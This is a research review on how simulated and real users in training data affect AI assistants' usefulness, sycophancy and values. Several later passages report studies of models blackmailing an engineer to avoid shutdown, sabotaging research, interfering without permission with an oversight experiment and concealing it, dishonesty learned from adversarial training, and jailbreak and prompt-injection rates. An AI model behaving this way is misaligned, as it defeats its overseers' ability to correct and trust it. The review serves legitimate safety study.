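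A conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80% of the task, ended properly, avoided gross errors and got past at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. That is a large improvement, but more than half still failed a fairly lenient test.

### How role-played users differ from people

Assistants prompted to play users seldom end the conversation. Naous and colleagues tested whether simulators stopped where real people had, using a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and premature endings. UserLM scored 63.5, and four prompted assistants scored between 1.4 and 15.3. The prompted assistants' messages also read like an assistant's. A commercial detector of AI text rated real users' messages 90% likely to be human-written on average, UserLM's 80% and the prompted assistants'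 at most 3%.

They also slip out of the user role. In one test, a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, supplied an answer in 61% of cases, and UserLM in 6%. In another test, the assistant failed to answer and suggested a different topic. GPT-4o gave up its original question 29% of the time and UserLM 5%.

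Naous and colleagues suspect that the ease with which role-played users are diverted is related to sycophancy. If so, an assistant trained with them will get little practice with people who hold their ground. A stronger model doesn't necessarily help, since GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two of the six measures.

Cooperative users can also make an assistant look better than it is. When GPT-4o helped simulated users with maths and programming problems, its average score was 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. But a simulator can also make a task too hard by explaining it badly, so a lower score doesn't prove that the simulator is realistic.

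Simulated users can make an agent seem either more or less successful than it is with real users. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one agent completed tasks on τ-bench, a test in which it uses tools to carry out a user's requests. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users, 82.4 to 84.4% with three leading commercial models playing the user, and about 48% with two small Qwen models. All the simulators trained specifically to play users came closer, with success rates within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with real users.

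### How often real users are hostile

Developers who want to simulate difficult users need to know how common such users are. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* used two detectors to look for them in 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with about 1.5 million user turns. The first searched for patterns of words, such as insults and threats addressed to the assistant or orders to ignore its instructions. The second was OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects toxic content whether or not it is aimed at the assistant.

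At least one detector flagged about 5% of user turns, but many of the flags were false alarms. An AI judge confirmed 82% of the flags from the jailbreak patterns but only 12% of those from the profanity patterns. Of the turns that only the moderation tool flagged for harassment or hate, 8% were aimed at the assistant, and most of the others asked for things like racist jokes. After correcting for such errors, the study estimates that 0.90% of user turns mistreat the assistant, counting jailbreak attempts and pressure for sexual content as well as abuse.

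This estimate could be too low, because a human reader found four cases in a sample of 29 turns that neither detector had flagged.

Jailbreaks and insults follow different patterns over a conversation:

| Flagged behaviour | First user turn | Second | Twelfth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion, including jailbreaks | 1.14% | 0.53% | 0.74% |
| Abuse, including insults and threats | 0.84% | lower than the first | 1.25% |

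People who use jailbreaks tend to open with a prepared one, and many use the same text. The 6,403 turns flagged as jailbreaks contained only 2,199 distinct texts. Abuse becomes more common later in the conversation, which suggests frustration. Within conversations that lasted at least twelve turns, the rate of abuse rose from 0.53% at the second turn to 1.25% at the twelfth, so ruder people staying longer can't explain the rise. The patterns used to detect abuse often gave false alarms, and these rates are not corrected for them, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the levels.

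A simulated user who is rude from the first message to the last would match neither pattern. A set of single jailbreak prompts would not match them either, since it leaves out the people who lose patience. Hostility also seems to depend on what the assistant has just done. The word patterns flagged 3.16% of user turns that followed a reply containing an apology, compared with 1.66% of those that followed other replies. The apology may not have caused the difference, since difficult conversations could produce both apologies and anger.

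These conversations date from April to August 2023 and come from a model-comparison site, so the rates may not apply to assistants in ordinary use. The share of first messages flagged for harassment or hate ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models. Users sent these messages before the model had replied, so much of the difference must come from who chose each model or what they wanted to test on it. A developer who copies the user mix from a log therefore also copies the audience of a particular model.

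### One assistant trained with different users

The main experiment in *Quantifying the Utility* provides the most direct evidence that a simulator's realism matters. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B with different simulators, all built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Each conversation had up to five user messages. Two judge models read the conversation and a summary of what the user wanted, then scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Every run used the same starting assistant, judges and training method, and around 100,000 simulated conversations.

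Then 283 people compared the assistants. The researchers assigned each person a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement, and let them choose the subject. Participants wrote to two unnamed assistants at once for at least five turns, picked the better reply each time and continued from it. With ties counted as half a win, the results were:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
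|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played users vs. starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs. trained with role-played users | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1% |

Training an assistant with role-played users made no measurable difference to real people, although the judges' scores rose considerably during training. Participants often found this assistant's writing stiff and full of bullet points. They more often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and attentive to context, though some found its writing too long or too literary.

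Besides writing different follow-up messages, the two simulators in this study started conversations differently. The role-playing model invented the opening request, while conversations with the fine-tuned simulator began with a real user's first message. The human study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from more realistic reactions and how much from better openings.

A second test helps to separate them. WildBench contains 1,024 difficult conversations held out from WildChat, each with a checklist of about 11 requirements for the final reply. Three other judge models checked the replies, and an assistant won a comparison if it met more of the requirements:

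| Users in training | Wins against the starting assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-played from the start | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Real first message, then role-played | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Real first message, then role-played with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Real first message, then fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Starting conversations with real messages accounts for 3.0 of the 7.9 percentage points between the simplest role-play and the fine-tuned simulator. When every conversation began with a real message, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still won 60.0% of comparisons with the one trained on role-played follow-ups. Personas added little, as the assistant trained with them won 51.0% of comparisons with the one trained without them, which is too close to 50% to tell which was better.

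The fine-tuned simulator helped most with open-ended work such as creative writing, where the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the one trained with the simplest role-play. It made no significant difference in maths or programming, where the quality of an answer depends less on how the assistant handles the user.

The researchers trained only one assistant with each simulator, so their intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs. However, the simulators ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

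Using a larger model to role-play users did not significantly improve results. When a newer 32-billion-parameter model replaced a 14-billion-parameter one in playing personas, the share of requirements met rose from 57.5% to 59.2%. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the share from 61.5% to 64.8%, and the assistant trained with the larger simulator won 56.8% of direct comparisons. The researchers suggest that a more capable role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more of the variety in its data.

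### Assistants that meet unfamiliar users

An assistant might do well only with the simulator it trained with. To test this, the researchers paired each trained assistant with every simulator, plus one fine-tuned on WildChat conversations from a later period. The columns show how the assistant was trained, and the scores are the judges' ratings on a scale of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Role-played users | Role-played users with personas | Fine-tuned simulator |
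|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played from the start | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-played with personas | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later conversations | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistants looked nearly identical with users role-played from the start. With the simulator from the later period, the assistant trained on the simplest role-play fell almost 10 points behind. The gap between assistants also grew over the conversation when the user was a fine-tuned simulator, but stayed about the same when the user was role-played.

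A test that reuses the training simulator can therefore miss a serious weakness. RLVER's test of emotional support has this problem. The Tsinghua study of validation-seekers partly avoids it by using real people's Reddit posts.

The researchers also trained an assistant without a simulator, by giving it real conversations up to a user's message and rewarding it for its next reply alone. This assistant met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, about the same as the 61.5% for the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, and beat every assistant trained with role-played users. The method has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests a single reply to a real conversation, and training with the fine-tuned simulator gave slightly better results in all the tests with simulated users. Even so, much of the benefit seems to come from exposure to real users' messages, and a simulator is only one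 way to provide it.

### Changing only how users write

A fine-tuned simulator changes both how users write and what they do next. Doan and colleagues changed only the writing. They had a model restate the user messages in existing conversations in a persona's voice, while keeping the request the same. They then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus on four versions of the same 79,817 conversations, with the loss on assistant turns only. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and GSM8K tests maths:

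| User turns | Assistant turns | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| Original | Rewritten without a persona | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| Restyled | Original | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| Restyled | Rewritten for the restyled user | 69.7% | 67.0% |

The first and third versions had identical replies, so only the user turns can explain the difference between them. Restyling those turns lowered the IFEval score by 3.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.7), averaged over three training runs. Like the classroom requests for insecure code, this result shows that text a model sees in training but isn't trained to produce can affect its later behaviour. However, IFEval measures skill at following instructions rather than values, and the effect here was harmful.

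One possible cause is a mismatch between messages and replies. In a strict check, only about three in four restyled messages kept exactly the same request, and the rest added or dropped something. An old reply may then ignore part of the new message, and many such examples could teach a model to overlook instructions. Doan and colleagues retrained a model on only the conversations whose restyled messages kept the exact request, and its scores barely changed. But they used the version with rewritten replies, where a mismatch was already less likely.

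Restyled messages helped only when the replies were written for them. The model trained on restyled messages with new replies scored 5.7 points higher on IFEval than the one trained on restyled messages with old replies. Two judge models also preferred its replies to real users 57 to 60% of the time, after adjusting for length. Compared with the model trained on the original data, it scored only 1.8 points higher on IFEval and 3.1 points lower in maths.

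Training with messy users did not make any version measurably better at handling messy prompts. The researchers added typing errors, removed punctuation and had new personas rewrite the test questions, but found no reliable difference between the models in how much their scores fell. This counts against the idea that an assistant learns to cope with whatever kinds of users its training includes, at least when those users differ only in style.

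The model trained on restyled messages and matching replies mirrored users' emoji much more closely than the model trained on the original data, and their formality somewhat more closely. The content of its answers stayed about as stable between users as the other model's did. That is mildly reassuring, since an assistant that copies a user's tone might also start to copy their opinions. However, the test varied only the voice of each request, and no user pressed a false claim.

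### What users think but don't say

Phan and colleagues used ThoughtTrace to supply the reasons that logs leave out. In this dataset, people reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the reply. The researchers trained their simulator, MIMESIS, to write a private thought before each public message. They also identified 13 habits in the data, such as judging a reply by unstated standards or gradually changing the requirements, and rewarded the simulator for showing them at plausible moments.

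They then trained agents with either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 in the user's role and tested them in eight environments with nine other simulators. Agents trained with MIMESIS scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. In a further version, a coaching model turned the simulator's private thoughts into advice on each of the agent's replies, and the average rose to 31.1. These tests show that the skills transfer between simulators, but no people took part, so they did not measure whether the skills transfer to real users.

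*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* also gives simulated users private thoughts and a rating of each reply from 1 to 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the training labels from WildChat logs, rather than users providing them. It classed 85% of users' reactions as neutral, 14% as critical and 1% as praise.

The researchers compared the simulators with people using 909 conversations that real users had rated. The trained simulators' ratings correlated with the users' ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, depending on model size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted assistants. Even the highest correlation is moderate, so when a simulated user's satisfaction is the reward, as it was in the experiments on validation-seekers, it may be a poor guide to how real people would have rated the conversation.

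The assistants trained with these simulators improved, but the choice of simulator made little difference. All began from the same Qwen2.5-1.5B, which met 28.8% of the WildBench requirements. With an external judge supplying the reward, it met 39.8% after training with a role-played user, 40.6% with an ordinary fine-tuned simulator and 41.1% with one that also generated private thoughts. Using the last simulator's ratings as the reward instead gave 41.4%. Scores for the same assistant varied by up to a percentage point between tests, so most of the differences among the four trained assistants could be noise.

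The gap between role-played and fine-tuned follow-ups was 0.8 points here, compared with 5.1 in *Quantifying the Utility*, which trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. This weakens the case for fine-tuned simulators somewhat. Both studies began conversations with real messages, but they used different simulators, judges and scoring schedules, and the earlier study's simulators were more than three times as large. The advantage of realistic users may therefore depend on details that nobody has yet varied one at a time.

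### How close these results come to values

Among the outcomes in these studies, neutrality and cultural sensitivity come closest to a value. *Quantifying the Utility* sorted the WildBench requirements into categories and found that training with the fine-tuned simulator improved the assistant most over its starting point in three of them: neutrality and cultural sensitivity, specific detail, and clarity. Training with role-played users reliably improved only clarity.

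The category covers impartiality, avoidance of bias and respect for different cultures. One of its two published examples is whether an analysis covers both good and bad aspects of a company's culture, and the other is whether a reply stays polite and professional with a confused user. An assistant could satisfy both and still agree with a user's false claim. The improvement may mean that the assistant became fairer or only more tactful, and the checklist can't show which.

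The human preferences are also hard to interpret as evidence about values. Participants were working on their own writing, where a reply is seldom true or false, and some may have liked an assistant because it praised their ideas. The 58% win rate is compatible with an assistant that became more honest, less honest or neither. The experiment didn't test whether the assistants refuse harmful requests.

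Simulators trained on real logs may be little help with refusal, because developers tend to remove the worst users before training. *Quantifying the Utility*, the study of private ratings, and Gul and colleagues all used the non-toxic part of WildChat. Such filters can miss a jailbreak that contains no toxic language, but they remove many of the people whose requests an assistant should refuse. A simulator trained on the remaining logs could imitate impatience and vague instructions realistically but give an assistant almost no practice with malicious users.

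Realistic simulated users can also fail to reward honesty. In the study of private ratings, the simulated user's thoughts cover only what a real user could notice, such as the format of a reply or a missed instruction, and leave out judgements that the user lacks the knowledge to make. This is sensible if the aim is to imitate people, but when these ratings are the reward, a confident falsehood may go unpenalised. An assistant can then learn to lie, as happened with Williams and colleagues' simulated customers, who couldn't see that their booking had failed.

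*Quantifying the Utility* released its trained assistants, which differ only in the users they met during training. Other researchers could run existing tests of sycophancy, honesty and over-refusal on them without training anything new. A difference between the assistants would be the first evidence from this line of work on whether more realistic users change an assistant's values as well as its usefulness.

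## Evidence from whole training pipelines and deployed models

Unlike most comparisons of simulators, reports on complete training pipelines measure values, sometimes in models that millions of people use. However, developers usually change the requests, the replies and much else at the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one change.

### Real conversations and synthetic tasks

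In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four base models separately on WildChat's real conversations and on Alpaca's synthetic tasks, and tracked the opinions the models expressed. The base models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and had been trained on ordinary text but not yet on dialogues.

At intervals during training, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. The questions came from prompts that people in 75 countries had written. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. When two of the researchers checked 100 answers, they agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

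On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. The model got close to its most neutral point within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca instead raised the average probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. WildChat also made models more neutral on the other topics.

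WildChat and Alpaca have very different users, but their assistant replies also differ, and in the same direction as the models trained on them. Bhatia and colleagues classified examples on related subjects from each dataset and found that 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. They think WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which wrote many of the replies and tended to avoid taking sides. Models that learned only to copy the replies would differ in the same way.

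Real users could still have had an indirect influence, because people who ask for opinions draw out GPT-3.5's caution more than Alpaca's short tasks do. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to have one model answer both sets of requests, then train on each set of answers.

A second experiment in the study kept the requests the same and varied which replies the training favoured. The researchers had a model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, then ran preference training in both directions. DPO moved the Llama model's answers on immigration strongly towards support when training favoured the supportive replies, and part of the way towards opposition when it favoured the opposing ones. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that penalises departures from the starting model, changed the answers very little in either case.

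### One open model, stage by stage

The 2026 post *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* follows a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo through each stage of its training. The post uses 43,960 test requests, each of which brings two of 265 values into conflict. A judge model rates how far a reply favours each value, and the combined ratings produce a ranking of the values.

Supervised fine-tuning moved safety-related values up the ranking, including sensitivity to trauma and attention to a user's age. Preference training then moved them back down. The final stage of reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it used only tasks with answers that a program could check. The post attributes the initial rise to safety datasets in the fine-tuning mix. These datasets include both requests and replies, so the before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

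Bhatia and colleagues found that common preference datasets barely changed a model's opinions, but preference training clearly changed OLMo's values, as it did in Nguyen's coin-flip test. The two studies measured different things, and a model's opinions on immigration might stay the same even as the model becomes much more willing to help with harmful requests. In the post's test, a reply can often favour a value only by refusing, so a general change in refusal moves many values together. The researchers wrote a second version without refusals, but safety-related values still tended to move together.

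Three further experiments in the post show how difficult it is to attribute such changes to users:

- **Half of WildChat.** The researchers trained OLMo on only the half of WildChat that favoured safer values. It became safer than a copy trained on the full dataset, despite seeing fewer examples. But choosing half of the conversations changes the replies as well as the users.
- **Swapped preferences.** They reversed the labels in a set of preference data, so that training favoured the replies it had previously discouraged. Values linked to refusal then rose, and the changes were larger than with the original labels. The requests and both replies to each were the same in the two runs.
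- **Red-team requests.** They trained OLMo on Bai and colleagues' harmlessness comparisons. Although training favoured the safer of two replies to each request, the model became less safe. The researchers' explanation is that even the preferred replies were much less safe than those OLMo would have written itself.

Given the last result, a developer could add thousands of malicious users to the training data, consistently prefer the better reply to them, and still make a model more willing to help with harmful requests.

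Deleting bad replies doesn't always solve the problem either. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined, not from reinforcement learning. The researchers caution against applying this to other models. An obvious remedy would be to remove fine-tuning examples that show an unwanted trait, but the same team's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reports that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. The team examined traits including blackmail in a contrived test and expressions of negative emotion.

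Removing the replies that most obviously display a trait therefore doesn't always remove the trait. The remaining replies could carry it less visibly, or the requests could contribute, and a filter's failure isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Advice for users who face a dilemma

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results on the data it uses to train Claude. In 2025, researchers tested models from several companies as autonomous agents in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model was given information that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models, including Claude, threatened to reveal the affair. This is an example of agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions to pursue its own goals or protect itself.

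In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's behaviour mainly to gaps in its safety training, which at the time of Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations, Claude fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

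They first tried training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dialogues with scenarios much like the tests. In each dialogue, the assistant had a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, but did not take the unethical option. For a second version, they gave the model instructions about honesty and respect for rules while it wrote its replies, then removed the instructions before training. In these replies, the model explained its ethical reasons more fully.

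In the next dataset, the user faces the dilemma. In one dialogue, a security architect for a regional power grid describes attacks that move faster than staff can approve a response, and asks how much more the automated defences should do without approval. The assistant in this dialogue has no goal of its own to protect and no tools to misuse. It declines to pick a threshold, suggests investigating an earlier failure and speeding up the approval process, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

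The table gives the average rate of misaligned behaviour in three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| None of these datasets | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with more ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
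| Advice to users with dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites users' prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without the step that rewrites the replies | 19% |

The advice dialogues achieved the same improvement as the largest test-like dataset while using about one twenty-eighth as much text. They also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which covers many other situations. Training on test-like scenarios can improve test results while leaving the problem in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later Claude models.

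The last two rows of the table suggest that the benefit came more from the revised replies than from the users' dilemmas. To write the dataset, Claude drafted a user's message, revised it, and wrote a reply with added instructions in the system prompt. It then rewrote the reply after reading the relevant part of Claude's constitution, a document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Skipping this final rewrite removed most of the benefit, even though the users still asked about the same kinds of dilemmas. The results did not reliably change when Claude skipped revising the user's message.

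The rewriting also complicates the efficiency comparison, because Kutasov and colleagues describe no similar rewriting for the test-like scenarios. With added instructions but no rewriting, the test-like data reduced misalignment to about 3% and the advice data only to 19%, although the test-like dataset was about ten times as large. The advice data's advantage might therefore come largely from more careful replies. A fairer comparison would rewrite the replies in both datasets and use the same amount of text.

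The prompt ablation tests only a small change to the users. Its revision step aimed to make their messages more natural, because Claude's drafts tended to be long and well organised, with users who introduced themselves by name and explained too much. This revision apparently had little effect on misalignment. The ablation did not replace the users with people who have no dilemma, or who want help with something unethical. The study also did not train a model on equally thoughtful replies to ordinary requests.

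Kutasov and colleagues also mention a result that resembles inoculation prompting in reverse. They trained a model on highly aligned replies preceded by a system prompt telling it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misalignment more than training without the prompt. Wichers and colleagues' formula would predict this, because the prompt makes the model behave worse before training, so the good replies teach it a larger correction. However, the added text came from the developer, not from a user.

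Some improvements required no dialogues with users. The researchers trained models on documents discussing Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, followed by general chats. In one experiment, training on a large collection of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. When the researchers converted documents about the constitution into user questions and assistant answers, the models retained less of the content. The documents' benefit also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

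### Why a score of zero proves little

Anthropic has used these methods in every Claude model since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. That score is much weaker evidence for the advice dialogues than the Sonnet 4 experiments, because the released model's training also changed in many other ways.

Models from other companies now also score zero. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on the blackmail scenario and a similar one about corporate espionage. No model took the harmful action in any of the 48 runs. The original scenarios had been public long enough that developers could have trained their models to handle them. Three runs per condition are too few to rule out rare failures, but the results show that a low score doesn't require Anthropic's dataset.

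Good behaviour on the older tests doesn't extend to every conflict between a model and the people it works for. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a newer scenario, a simulated AI laboratory where a planned experiment would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered with the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.5 in 8, though both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 and kept it secret in 11. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would cause such failures, partly by testing Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these rates aren't a fair comparison of the models.

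### The same requests with tools around them

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues changed the setting of a request but not the user's words. They used reinforcement learning on tasks in which most users made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak. The original tasks had a short system prompt or none. For some of these tasks, they added longer and more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances in which helping might be acceptable. They also added descriptions of tools that were not useful for the request.

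Models trained on a mix that included these versions improved faster on the agentic tests. The post describes the reduction in misalignment as substantial in its introduction, but as small but significant in its results section. Differences between users can't explain the gain, because the users' messages were the same.

The result fits the idea that training needs to cover varied situations. In Dubiński and colleagues' models, a coding template became a cue for bad behaviour. Similarly, a plain chat might become the cue for refusal if a model practises refusing only in plain chats. Adding more kinds of malicious user would not fix this if they all appeared in the same setting. However, the experiment changed the tools and the system prompts together, so it can't show which of them helped.

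### Practice with users who push back

Anthropic has also built training scenarios from the ways real people put pressure on Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people asked for advice on what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier judged Claude's behaviour sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, and in 25% of those about relationships. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

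People disagreed with Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all advice conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where people disagreed with it and 9% of those where they didn't. Pressure from users may have caused the difference, but people might also push back more in the kinds of conversation where Claude is already more likely to flatter them.

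The researchers identified common forms of pressure, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. They built synthetic relationship scenarios around these pressures to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. For each scenario, Claude wrote two replies and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution. Unlike in RLVER, the simulated person's satisfaction therefore did not determine the reward. This kind of training can include users who want validation without rewarding the assistant for providing it.

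The researchers tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Each model continued each conversation from partway through, with the earlier replies presented as its own. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved in other areas of personal advice.

This test is demanding because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said. It also uses real users' messages, which many of the smaller studies lack. But Opus 4.7 differed from Opus 4.6 in many ways, and Anthropic explicitly makes no causal claim about the new data. The choice of conversations could also exaggerate the improvement if it included failures that Opus 4.6 would not always repeat.

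Even with a proper control, the result would not isolate the effect of the simulated users, because the new training added both difficult conversations and a grader that preferred candid replies. Controlled work on sycophancy has shown that the replies to insistent users can matter as much as whether those users are present. To separate the two, a useful control would apply the same grader to the same number of relationship questions from people who accept Claude's first answer.

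### Business skills and adversarial agents

Opus 4.7 also provides a case in which training made honesty worse. The evidence is a short passage in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 4.8. The passage concerns Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs test in which a model manages a simulated retail business.

According to Anthropic, some of Opus 4.7's training focused on "business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". The company found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. The newer model did not show the same misaligned behaviour in Vending-Bench, but it did less well in business because it was more susceptible to scammers and worse at negotiating with other agents.

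The passage doesn't establish that hostile counterparts taught the assistant to be dishonest, although it looks that way. Anthropic doesn't specify who or what played the adversarial agents, or whether their messages appeared as user turns. It also removed the business training together with the training against adversaries. Bargaining with opponents who lie might reward lying in return, but a reward for profit could teach the same habit even when every customer and supplier is honest.

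It is also unclear how Anthropic concluded that this training contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7. Kutasov and colleagues describe a standard practice of training with and without an environment suspected of causing a problem. Anthropic may have made this comparison for Opus 4.7, which would give the claim good support. But the passage reports no comparison or effect size, so outsiders can't judge how much of the dishonesty came from this training.

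Opus 4.8 was much more honest than its predecessor in several other tests. For example, Anthropic reports a tenfold reduction in overconfidence. Removing the business training might have helped, but the two models differ in other ways.

Removing it may have caused problems beyond scams. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the system card, thezvi strongly suspects that the change explains the model's weaker resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file for an agent to find. In tests where Claude operated a computer without extra safeguards and reasoned before acting, a single attack succeeded 7.14% of the time against Opus 4.8, up from 0.46% against Opus 4.7.

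The browser tests showed the opposite trend, however. Successful attacks fell from 40.0% to 31.5% of attempts under similar conditions. The attackers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, which put that model at a disadvantage. The explanation is therefore plausible but unproven. If it is right, the model learned some useful suspicion as well as dishonesty from practice against adversaries, and developers would need a way to keep the suspicion without the dishonesty.

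The two reports on Opus 4.7 also show why a single measure of honesty can mislead. Anthropic found the model less likely to flatter people who asked about their relationships, but part of its training had made it more dishonest in other settings.

### Real users' ratings as reward

In the controlled experiments on validation-seekers, a language model supplied the users' reactions, but OpenAI had a similar problem with reactions from real people. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

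OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed, among other things, how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company initially thought that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had given a simpler explanation, that it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

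A small calculation shows how a new reward can have this effect without any change in the users. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply one point more than a flattering one, while users' ratings give the flattering reply two points more. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, flattery wins when:

2w > 1 − w

Endorsement wins once w, the weight on users' ratings, exceeds one third. In the earlier example with two kinds of user, it won once validation-seekers made up more than one third of users. Giving more weight to everyone's ratings can therefore have the same result as adding users who want validation.

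OpenAI's accounts describe a change in how much users' reactions counted, but don't break the ratings down by type of user. They support the general claim that rewarding an assistant for pleasing people can make it sycophantic. They can't show whether a minority of users had an outsized influence, or whether a different mix of users would have prevented the problem. Because OpenAI introduced several changes together, the accounts also can't show how sycophantic the ratings alone would have made the model.

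The episode is more informative about testing. OpenAI had tried the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and most of its other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Measuring whether users like a model is a poor check on training that rewards it for being liked, because users' preference for agreeable replies affects both.

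### Predicting side effects from the data

The finding about Opus 4.7 suggests that developers often can't tell from reading a dataset what a model will learn from it, which makes controlled comparisons more necessary. The finding also helped motivate *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, and the University of California, Berkeley. They used automated searches to find small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

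Each dataset contained about 150 requests and replies. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on each one and checked for one of eight behaviours, such as threatening the user, resisting shutdown or responding as if it were the 19th century. They kept 6,575 datasets that made the chosen behaviour more common. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologised repeatedly when criticised. When the researchers trained five other models on each dataset, 72% of the datasets had the same side effect in all five.

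Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets. Participants could read all the examples and chose from the list of eight behaviours. Excluding four people who failed an attention check left 168 predictions, of which 63% were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The chance level is so high because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours, and any of them counted as a correct answer. When the only correct answer was the behaviour the search had targeted, participants were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Both scores suggest that experts had limited ability to predict the effects.

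GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading language model, got 86% right under the first scoring rule and 57% under the second. Much of the difference came from the model choosing resistance to shutdown, an outcome that 67% of the datasets caused. Even 57% is far better than the human result, so automated checks could help developers notice risky data before training.

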